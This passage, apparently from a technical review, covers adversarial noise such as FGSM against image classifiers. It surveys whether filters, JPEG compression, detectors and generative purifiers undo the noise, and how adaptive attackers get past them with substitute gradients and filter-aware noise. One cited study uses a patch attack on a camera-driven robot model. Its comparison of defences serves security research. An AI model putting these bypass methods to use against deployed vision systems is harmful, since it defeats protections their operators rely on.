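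Digits are so alike that a defender can remove the noise without a filter, by subtracting noise collected from other images. Osadchy and colleagues collected the noise that made their network classify 200 pictures of a 1 as a 2, then subtracted these stored patterns, one at a time, from 200 other attacked 1s. They recovered the correct label every time, and the first pattern they tried was enough in 90% of cases. The same method hardly ever worked on photographs, succeeding on only 3 of 1,200 images of lions that the network had classified as roosters. The photographs carried noise designed to resist filters, but that design doesn't by itself protect against subtraction. The noise in these tests was aimed at a chosen label, so it was not plain FGSM. Still, the difference between digits and photographs fits the earlier finding that noise depends much more on the image in a deep network trained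 on photographs than in a simple task.

The results on digits are therefore a poor guide to photographs, where thresholding is no longer an option either.

### Photographs and the median filter

The claim that FGSM noise is easy to filter is based on an ImageNet experiment by Osadchy and colleagues. They attacked CNN-F, an early convolutional network that correctly labelled 55.2% of their 1,000 photographs before the attack. FGSM changed the label in 97.8% of cases, using a step they describe as very small. A 5 by 5 median filter restored the correct label for 60.81% of the FGSM images, but for only 16.2% of those made by an optimisation attack.

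They chose the median filter because it removed more FGSM noise than averaging, Gaussian and Laplacian filters did. Averaging removes more of the attack than the median does when the noise is idealised, so the result suggests that the median's tendency to blur edges less matters more in practice than this advantage.

Xu and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking of attacks in the same year. They attacked MobileNet on 100 ImageNet photographs that it had labelled correctly. Their FGSM step was two brightness levels. The next table gives the accuracy after each filter. The optimisation-based attacks are DeepFool and several versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the last column is for unattacked photographs.

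| Filter | FGSM | Iterative gradient sign | Optimisation-based attacks | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% to 11% | 69.7% |
| 5-bit colour | 2% | 0% | 7% to 68% | 69.4% |
| 4-bit colour | 5% | 4% | 38% to 84% | 68.0% |
| Non-local means | 10% | 25% | 43% to 87% | 65.4% |
| 2 by 2 median | 22% | 28% | 72% to 85% | 65.4% |
| 3 by 3 median | 33% | 41% | 66% to 81% | 62.1% |

The 3 by 3 median was the best of these filters against FGSM, but it still left two thirds of the photographs mislabelled. The same filter came close to its ceiling of 89% against the optimisation-based attacks, so the damage that filtering does to the photographs cannot explain the poor result on FGSM.

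The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 with a different network, a DenseNet, and a step of four brightness levels. A 2 by 2 median filter raised accuracy from 15% to 38% under FGSM and from 8% to 56% under the iterative attack. Under the optimisation-based attacks, accuracy with the filter reached between 83% and 88%. The filter also lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures from 94.84% to 89.29%, a bigger drop than on ImageNet's larger pictures.

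Xu and colleagues also used filters to detect attacks. Their detector compares the network's probabilities before and after filtering and flags the image if they differ too much. They chose a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the ordinary pictures used to set it. On ImageNet, the best combination of three filters detected 43.4% of successful FGSM images and 64.4% of iterative ones, but at least 78.6% of those from each optimisation-based attack. On CIFAR-10 it detected only 20.8% of the FGSM images. The detector also flags an image when a filter replaces one wrong label with another, so these low rates mean that filtering often left the network's probabilities much as they were.

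### Printing, photographing and larger steps

Kurakin and colleagues tested how often FGSM images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They printed original and attacked ImageNet photographs on an ordinary office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone, and cropped out each picture automatically. They then gave the cropped pictures to Inception v3. Printing and photographing an image combines mild versions of several filters, including blur, noise and changes in brightness.

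Each test was run on two sets of 102 images, one chosen at random and one selected to favour the attacker. The network labelled the selected images correctly before the attack and mislabelled them afterwards with at least 80% confidence. The table gives the restoration rates. The iterative attack is the version that only pushes away from the correct label.

| Step in brightness levels | FGSM, random images | FGSM, selected images | Iterative, random images | Iterative, selected images |
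|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% |

FGSM fooled only about 35 to 50 of the 102 random images at each step size, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. FGSM was harder to undo than the iterative attack at every step size, and much harder to undo at 16 levels than at 2. Both differences are much larger than a few points. The iterative attack aimed at the least likely label was the easiest to undo, with restoration rates between 72.2% and 93.1% across the two sets of images.

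Photographing lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by only 5 to 7 percentage points for the random images used in the FGSM tests. For the selected images at 16 levels, the network recognised 81.8% of the unattacked pictures after photographing, but only 5.1% of the FGSM versions.

Kurakin and colleagues also used a computer to apply single transformations to 1,000 images attacked at 16 levels. Changing the brightness or contrast restored the correct label for fewer than 5% of the FGSM images. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression restored more, reaching 80% to 90% for the iterative attacks. FGSM was again the most resistant attack. Xu and colleagues point out that even JPEG compression at a quality of 10 out of 100, which visibly ruins a picture, restored the correct label for at most 30% of the FGSM images. They add that the experiment did not measure how much such heavy compression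 reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly used filters as a baseline for better defences. FGSM also resisted filtering in image forgery localisation, where a network marks the altered parts of a picture. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization*, attacked four such networks with FGSM steps of one to three brightness levels. They tried JPEG compression, resizing, added Gaussian noise and median filtering at various strengths. None of these helped noticeably against FGSM, though they had some effect against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

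A trained network did far better. It takes the attacked picture and adds a second perturbation intended to cancel the first. Peng and colleagues trained it only on FGSM images, but it also worked against five other attacks. For CoDE, one of the four networks, FGSM reduced the score for finding altered pixels to 24.3% of its normal value, and the second perturbation restored it to 99.7%. Adding a perturbation to unattacked pictures lowered the score to 94.8% of normal.

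As with the learned denoisers described earlier, training a network to match the original picture's pixels worked poorly. When Peng and colleagues did this, CoDE's score under FGSM recovered to only 50.6% of normal. Training the network to restore CoDE's internal features instead brought the score to 91.1%, and a second round of training raised it further.

Some of the recovered scores are suspiciously high. On one dataset, MVSS-Net reached 116.5% of its normal score on repaired FGSM pictures, compared with 103.5% on repaired pictures that had not been attacked. The FGSM noise in these tests was computed from the true map of altered pixels, so it may have contained part of the answer, as in label leaking. If so, the scores overstate how much of the damage the trained network repaired.

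In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter modelled on the retina. Current flows between neighbouring light-sensitive cells in the retina in proportion to the difference in their voltages, which evens out the voltages. The filter simulates this for 300 milliseconds with one cell per pixel, so it smooths the picture much as averaging does. The researchers trained the classifiers on the filtered pictures.

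Under FGSM, this filter gave accuracies of 56.94% with ResNet50, 70.89% with VGG19 and 56.04% with Inception v3. JPEG compression and reduced colour depth gave about 20%. Training on pictures with added salt-and-pepper noise raised ResNet50 to 75.71% and Inception v3 to 79.44%, but VGG19 fell slightly to 69.92%. Baseline performance in the paper was about 89%.

Smoothing worked better than rounding, as in the MobileNet results, where the median filters did better than reduced colour depth against FGSM. Training on filtered pictures probably helped too, because a classifier trained only on smooth pictures keeps its margin when the filter removes fine detail.

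Yue and colleagues also found that, with JPEG and reduced colour depth, accuracy was lower under PGD, about 10%, than under FGSM. This could be consistent with the photographing experiment, in which iterative attacks were easier to undo, because accuracy also counts pictures that an attack never fooled. PGD fooled more pictures than FGSM did when no defence was used, so accuracy could be higher under FGSM even if its restoration rate was lower.

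The lowest rates for sign-based noise come from Litman and Hajaj's CAPTCHA research. A 5 by 5 median filter restored the correct label for 3.97% of their images made with sign steps. When they scaled each pixel's change by the size of its gradient, instead of using only the sign, the rate rose to 14.07%. Adding a small change to the pixels with weak gradients lowered it to 3.07%.

This comparison suggests that sign noise survives filtering partly because it changes every pixel. If an attack mainly changes a few important places, a median filter can replace those pixels with values from nearby pixels that the attack changed less. However, the attacks took repeated steps towards a chosen label, within a scheme designed to resist the median filter, so 3.97% is not an estimate for one-step FGSM.

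### Why the results conflict

The next table sets the main results on ImageNet side by side.

| Experiment | Network | FGSM step in brightness levels | Filter | FGSM restored | Comparison attack restored | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osadchy and colleagues | CNN-F | "very small" | 5 by 5 median | 60.81% | 16.2% (optimisation) | 55.2% before filtering |
| Xu and colleagues | MobileNet | 2 | 3 by 3 median | about 33% | roughly 62% to 81% (optimisation) | 69.7% to 62.1% |
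| Kurakin and colleagues | Inception v3 | 2 | print and photograph | 61.1% | 71.7% (iterative) | 71.6% to 65.7% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Inception v3 | 16 | print and photograph | 12.5% | 40.4% (iterative) | 85.3% to 79.8% |

The way images were counted explains part of the first row. The 60.81% cannot be a share of exactly 1,000 images, because it has two decimal places, whereas 16.2% could be 162 out of 1,000. The 60.81% is also higher than CNN-F's accuracy on unattacked photographs, so it probably excludes photographs that the network mislabelled before the attack.

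If the FGSM rate counts only photographs that CNN-F originally labelled correctly, and the optimisation rate counts all 1,000, the two rates are not directly comparable. Dividing the optimisation rate of 16.2% by the 55.2% of photographs labelled correctly gives a comparable rate of about 29%. FGSM noise would then be about twice as easy to undo as the optimised noise, instead of nearly four times. It would still be easier to undo, so the difference in counting alone cannot explain why this experiment disagrees with the others.

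The step size clearly affects how often the correct label is restored. The photographing experiment used the same network, attack and procedure throughout, and the restoration rate fell from 61.1% to 12.5% as the step grew from 2 to 16 levels. FGSM did not fool many more images at the larger steps, as the plateau described earlier shows, but its errors became much harder to undo. A larger push-to-margin ratio or a larger retained share would have this effect, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The retained share can grow with the step because processing such as JPEG rounding removes faint noise more completely than strong noise.

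The selected images, on which the network was most confident in its error, give some support to the ratio, because FGSM noise survived better on them than on random images. But for the iterative attack, the selected images were easier to restore than random ones, even though the network was just as confident. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through subtle, coordinated changes to many pixels, and that photographing the image destroys this coordination.

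In the MobileNet experiment too, confidence was a misleading guide to what filters could undo. The network's average confidence was 64% on FGSM images and 99.7% on iterative ones, yet filters restored the correct label more often on the iterative images. Xu and colleagues had set the Carlini–Wagner attacks to produce confident errors, so those images were not borderline cases either. If confidence determined what a filter could undo, FGSM should have been the easiest of these attacks to remove.

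The earlier example of an overshooting step shows how a less confident error can be harder for a filter to remove. An iterative attack stops at the peak loss of 1.30, 6 brightness levels from the original. FGSM with a step of 10 overshoots the peak and ends 10 levels from the original, where the loss is 0.90 and the network is less confident in the wrong label.

If a filter shrinks the noise evenly, the correct label returns on that loss curve when the remaining noise equals a step of less than about 1.07 levels. The filter therefore has to leave less than 18% of the noise from the iterative attack, or less than 11% of the noise from FGSM. A filter that leaves 15% undoes the iterative attack but not FGSM. A weak filter can even help FGSM, since leaving 60% of the noise takes the picture back to the curve's peak.

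This account is incomplete because real filters also rearrange the noise, but it shows why the push-to-margin ratio, measured on the unfiltered picture, can underestimate how well FGSM noise will survive. In the MobileNet experiment, the FGSM noise had more than twice the Euclidean length of the iterative noise and twice its maximum norm, so the filter had more noise to remove. This difference in size cannot fully explain why FGSM noise survived better, because it also did so in the photographing experiment, where both attacks had the same limit on each pixel.

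This reasoning makes the poor result for optimised noise on CNN-F harder to explain. The optimisation method searches for the smallest perturbation that works, so a filter should undo it easily, as it did with the Carlini–Wagner images. One possible reason is that Osadchy and colleagues capped the number of iterations to save time. Stopping the search early may leave more noise than the attack needs, which would help the noise survive filtering. Nobody can check this from the published rates, since they do not include the size of the noise.

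**The filter's size** also accounts for some of the difference. On MobileNet, enlarging the median filter from 2 by 2 to 3 by 3 raised accuracy under FGSM from 22% to 33%. A 5 by 5 window might raise it further, towards the 60.81% on CNN-F, though it would also blur the picture more. But the 3 by 3 window slightly lowered accuracy on most of the optimisation-based attacks, because the 2 by 2 window had already removed enough of their noise and more smoothing mainly damaged the picture. Window size can therefore help explain why FGSM did so badly on CNN-F, but not why the optimised noise did so well.

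**The network** determines how far a given step pushes the picture past the boundary. A step of two brightness levels fooled MobileNet on 99% of the photographs it had labelled correctly, but only roughly halved the accuracy of Inception v3. MobileNet's errors should therefore be harder to undo. The restoration rates are consistent with this, at about 33% for MobileNet and 61.1% for Inception v3, but they aren't directly comparable because the first comes from a median filter and the second from a camera. In the retina experiment, where the filter was the same, accuracy still varied by 15 percentage points between networks.

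The published results do not compare CNN-F and MobileNet with the same step and the same window, so they do not separate the effect of the network from those of the step and the filter. They also provide little evidence about newer designs. Litman and Hajaj included a vision transformer among their six networks but do not give its filter success rate separately, and the other ImageNet results here come from convolutional networks.

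**The task** matters when the network depends on details that a filter removes. Forgery localisation is an extreme case, because the evidence of an alteration may be a faint edge or a mismatch in the picture's own noise. A filter strong enough to remove the attack can also erase that evidence, which may be why ordinary filters helped so little against FGSM on the four networks in Peng and colleagues' study. But the same filters did help against the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same task, so the need for fine detail cannot by itself explain why FGSM was harder to undo.

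## When the attacker knows about the filter

The attackers in the previous tests were static, meaning they did not account for the filter. An adaptive attacker designs the noise to work after filtering, as Osadchy and colleagues did for their CAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA reverses the usual roles, since the website attacks the bot's classifier and the bot defends it with a filter.

### CAPTCHA noise that survives a median filter

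Their algorithm tests the filter as it builds the noise:

1. Pick a wrong label at random and start with a step size of 5, apparently on the 0 to 255 scale.
2. Take sign steps towards that label until the network gives it with at least 80% confidence.
3. Apply a 5 by 5 median filter to the result and classify it again.
4. If the correct label has returned, raise the step size by 5 and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

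The algorithm checks whether the filter still works and adds stronger noise until the filter fails, without ever computing a gradient through it. This took 1.01 seconds per photograph on average, about three times as long as plain FGSM.

Osadchy and colleagues then tried seven filters on 1,000 of these images. The most successful filter, non-local means, restored the correct label for three images, and the median and averaging filters restored it for none. The median filter was bound to fail on every image, because the algorithm stops only when that filter fails. The other six results are better evidence of how well the noise resists filtering, since the algorithm had not used those filters. But the seven did not include JPEG compression or a learned denoiser, and a bot can choose its filter after the website has published the picture. Litman and Hajaj acknowledge that solvers may respond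 to such noise with denoising, compression or retraining.

The drawback is visible noise, which Osadchy and colleagues concede is more noticeable than in earlier methods, though they consider the pictures easy to recognise. In a trial with 472 people, participants who had twelve pictures to choose from solved 86.67% of the challenges, in 7.66 seconds on average. A full test would consist of two challenges, and a person would pass it about 75% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a guessing bot. The trial had no version without noise, so it does not show how many of the errors the noise caused.

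Litman and Hajaj tried to reduce the noise in 2026. Besides choosing easier target labels, they changed the step itself. They divide the gradient by its largest absolute value, which gives a list *N* of numbers between −1 and 1, and then subtract from the picture

ε × *N* + ε₂ × (sign(*N*) − *N*)

The pixel with the steepest slope moves by ε, and a pixel with almost no slope moves by about ε₂. If ε₂ equals ε, the formula reduces to the ordinary sign step. A smaller ε₂ avoids moving every pixel by the full amount but still keeps some noise everywhere, which helps the attack against the median filter.

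On MobileNetV2, this reduced the noise's average Euclidean length from 24.05 to 16.96 with random targets, and to 12.44 when better targets were also used. For a 224 by 224 picture on the 0 to 1 scale, the drop to 12.44 is from about 16 brightness levels per value to about 8. Litman and Hajaj report no trial with people, so the shorter length is only indirect evidence that the pictures are easier to read. The median filter's 3.07% restoration rate is also about twice the 1.5% success rate that Osadchy and colleagues allow a bot in a secure CAPTCHA.

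### Why a filter cannot stay outside the attack

An attacker who knows about the filter can treat the filter and classifier as one longer classifier. If *g* is the filter and *f* the classifier, the label depends on *f*(*g*(*x*)), and the attacker can backpropagate through *g* to the original pixels. The resulting gradient shows how each original pixel affects the classifier's score for the filtered image.

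The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows the difference. Its weights are (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4), its constant is 0.14, and it gives the picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) a score of 0.3. A filter that replaces the first two pixels with their average, and the last two with theirs, changes the unattacked picture to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4). The picture's score falls to 0.16, which still gives the correct label.

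A static attacker moves the pixels in the directions (−, +, −, +). The two changes in each pair cancel, so the filtered picture and its score stay the same, even with a step of 0.45.

An adaptive attacker computes the gradient through the averaging filter. Each of the first two pixels then has an effective weight of (0.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.1, and each of the last two has (0.2 − 0.4)/2 = −0.1. To lower the score, the attacker shifts the pixels in the directions (−, −, +, +). Averaging preserves these shifts because both pixels in each pair move the same way. The score falls by 0.4 times the step, so the label flips once the step exceeds 0.40. With a step of 0.45, clipping stops the second pixel at 0, but the score still drops to −0.015.

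The filter made the attack harder, since a step of 0.214 was enough without it. The same happens with the 3 by 3 mean filter and independent random weights. A static attack retains 11% of its effect after filtering. An adaptive attacker gives each pixel the sign of the average weight across its window, which retains 27% of the effect if all the weights are equal in size. The filter then restores the label only up to a push-to-margin ratio of 3.7, compared with 9 against the static attack. For a 5 by 5 mean filter, the limit drops from 25 to 6.2.

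Averaging cancels patterns that flip from pixel to pixel but barely weakens broad ones, so noise designed to survive it tends to be smoother. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes one later CAPTCHA design, by Terada and colleagues, that puts the noise into low frequencies, where a median filter cannot remove it efficiently. Matsuura and colleagues instead blur the picture before adding FGSM noise, so a bot that blurs it again destroys the characters it needs to read. People also found these pictures relatively hard to read.

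### Filters that hide the gradient

Some filters, such as thresholding, have a gradient of zero nearly everywhere because a small change to a pixel almost never changes the output. The rounding in JPEG has the same effect. An attacker who backpropagates through such a filter learns nothing, so the defence looks strong. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave attackers a general way around filters in 2018, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. As Räber and colleagues explain, the attacker runs the picture through the real filter but uses the slopes of a smoother substitute when computing the gradient. The simplest substitute returns the picture unchanged. A more accurate one is a network trained to imitate the filter. If the filter is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

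In 2017, Guo and colleagues argued that JPEG compression was a very effective defence. That same year, Shin and Song bypassed it by replacing its rounding with a smooth approximation.

In 2025, Räber and colleagues measured how much knowing about the filter helps an attacker. They put several compression methods in front of a ResNet50 and attacked ImageNet photographs with PGD, changing each value by at most 4/255. The next table gives the share of photographs the network still labelled correctly.

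| Compression method | No attack | Attack ignores the compression | Gradients through the compression | Gradients through a trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 5.19% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 47.62% |

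The study labels the second column of results "black-box", but the attacker does use the classifier's gradients. The attacker does not know about the compression, which makes this a static attack in the sense used here.

JPEG looks excellent against that attacker, as accuracy drops by fewer than five percentage points compared with no attack. Accuracy falls to 8.72% against an attacker who computes gradients through a smooth version of JPEG. An attacker who crudely assumes that JPEG changes nothing still lowers it to 18.70%, without any training or knowledge of JPEG's slopes. The attack through the imitation took 100 steps and the others took ten, which may explain part of its advantage. With 400 steps, the attack through the smooth JPEG lowered accuracy to 0.26% on a smaller sample.

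The static result also depends on the classifier. With a vision transformer behind the same JPEG step, accuracy was 36.86% under the attack that ignored the compression and 0.88% under the best adaptive attack. All these attacks take many steps, so the figures do not measure accuracy under FGSM, although an attacker can use the same gradients in a single step.

Hyperprior, a learned compression method, is a clear case of gradient masking. Attacking through its true gradients did no damage, and replacing those gradients with random numbers made almost no difference. When the attack used gradients from a network that imitated Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

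Repeating a filter can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Räber and colleagues compressed each picture with JPEG 50 times in a row. An attack of up to 8/255 that followed the gradient through all 50 rounds left accuracy at 67.92%, barely below the 69.92% without an attack. When they computed the gradient through only one round and used the resulting attack against all 50, accuracy fell to 7.10%.

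### How much a filter raises the attacker's cost

Defenders can argue that a filter is useful even if attackers can get around it. In the four-pixel example, the filter nearly doubled the step the attacker needed, and two studies from 2026 found that attackers who adapted to a filter recovered only part of their attack's strength.

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked π0, a model that controls a robot arm from camera pictures and written instructions. They covered about 2% of the wrist camera's picture with a conspicuous patch optimised with 500 sign steps. The patch made the robot fail nearly every task it could otherwise complete. JPEG compression at quality 50 out of 100 cut the attack's success rate to 2%. When Tae and Lee included JPEG compression in the optimisation, the success rate rose to 28.7%, still far below the undefended rate.

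The protection varied between the four groups of tasks. At a quality of 75 or higher, the original patch still caused most tasks to fail in two of the groups. In the group with the longest tasks, the patch succeeded 16% to 21% of the time even at a quality of 10, so the 2% cannot be an average over all four groups. A single small patch that must work for every scene also differs from FGSM noise.

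The other study, *Control Your View* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), attacks image compression itself. It added noise that made learned compression methods reconstruct a completely different picture, chosen in advance. Applying mild JPEG compression first, at a quality of 90, defeated the attack on all four methods tested. When the attackers then included a smooth version of JPEG in their gradients, the attack largely succeeded on one method, marginally on a second and failed on the other two, even with up to 40,000 steps and changes to pixel values of up to a tenth of the brightness range.

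This attacker needed to control the whole output picture, whereas untargeted FGSM needs only one wrong label out of many. This shows that a filter that takes little compute can seriously hinder a demanding attack. The result is weak evidence that the filter would protect a classifier, and the JPEG results on ResNet50 suggest that it would not.

### Flagging pictures that change under a filter

A defender can also use the filter to detect adversarial images. Xu and colleagues' 2017 detector flags a picture if filtering changes the model's output probabilities too much. Across eleven static attacks, it caught 98% of successful adversarial images on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it caught far fewer of the FGSM images on those last two datasets.

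To beat this detector, an attacker must make the network give nearly the same wrong answer before and after filtering, so a wrong label on the filtered picture is not enough. The detector would often catch the CAPTCHA noise of Osadchy and colleagues. After median filtering, the sheepdog that the network had called a tandem bicycle with 97.7% confidence became a "chain-link fence" with 14.5%. The probability of a bicycle must have fallen by at least 83 percentage points, a change the detector would almost certainly notice. Detection helps someone protecting a classifier, who can refuse the picture, but not a bot that has to name the object.

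An adaptive attacker can add the detector's test to the objective by raising the probability of one wrong label for both the original and filtered images and penalising any difference between their predictions. Xu and colleagues argue that having to pass this test makes the attack considerably harder, even for an attacker who fully knows the defence, but they offer no guarantee and call for further work on adaptive attackers. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten other detection methods the same year, which gave reason for caution. The 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here test filters and purifiers but not this kind of detector, so they don't show how well it withstands adaptive attackers.

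### Generative purifiers

Purifiers try to replace a suspicious picture with a clean, natural-looking one. Räber and colleagues argue that some compression methods are hard to attack because their output is realistic. A realistic method replaces fine detail with plausible new detail, such as new leaf texture on a tree. This can cover the adversarial noise, and it avoids the unnatural artefacts that ordinary compression leaves behind.

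CRDR allows a fairly direct test, because the same network can run with low or high realism. In the table, high realism more than doubled accuracy under the attack that used true gradients, from 16.30% to 35.88%. The best adaptive attack on the high-realism version used gradients from a less realistic setting and left accuracy at 34.50%. On a sample of 5,000 photographs, increasing the number of attack steps lowered accuracy from 36.10% after ten steps to 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. Accuracy had nearly levelled off by then, so the remaining robustness is probably not just a result of stopping the attack too early.

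The successful noise also looked different, following the edges of objects instead of covering the picture evenly. Osadchy and colleagues had likewise expected repeated steps to tie the noise more closely to the picture and make it harder to filter.

Realism did not help classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of eleven of the strongest classifiers from a public ranking, most of them adversarially trained. Without CRDR, these networks were 58% to 71% accurate under PGD at 4/255. Adding it lowered the accuracy of every one, with and without an attack. Räber and colleagues suggest that the compression discards details the robust networks rely on, or that those networks fit too closely to unmodified photographs and PGD noise.

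Diffusion purifiers are meant to produce still more realistic pictures. They add random noise to the picture, then use a generative network to remove it in many small steps, in the hope of removing the adversarial noise too. Lee and Kim defeated a prominent version in 2023 and proposed an improved one, which kept 42.15% accuracy at 4/255. However, they tested it only with the attack that had broken the earlier version.

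Räber and colleagues first attacked the improved purifier using an imitation network, but the network could not reproduce the purifier's varied, random outputs, and the attack did not lower accuracy at 8/255. They then computed gradients through a weaker version of the purifier with only nine diffusion steps. They ran 100 attack steps on 64 correctly labelled pictures, and accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack. Allowing for the pictures that the defended network mislabels even without an attack, they estimated its accuracy under attack at about 20%.

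The outputs vary from run to run, so a picture can be misclassified once and classified correctly the next time. Nine of the 64 pictures (14.1%) never received a wrong label during the attack. The sample is too small for a precise estimate. It was kept small because the attack is slow, taking two days on two A100 processors. The defense can also be slow. Lee and Kim's purifier takes over an hour to process 100 pictures on a high-end graphics card, while CRDR takes 1.5 seconds.
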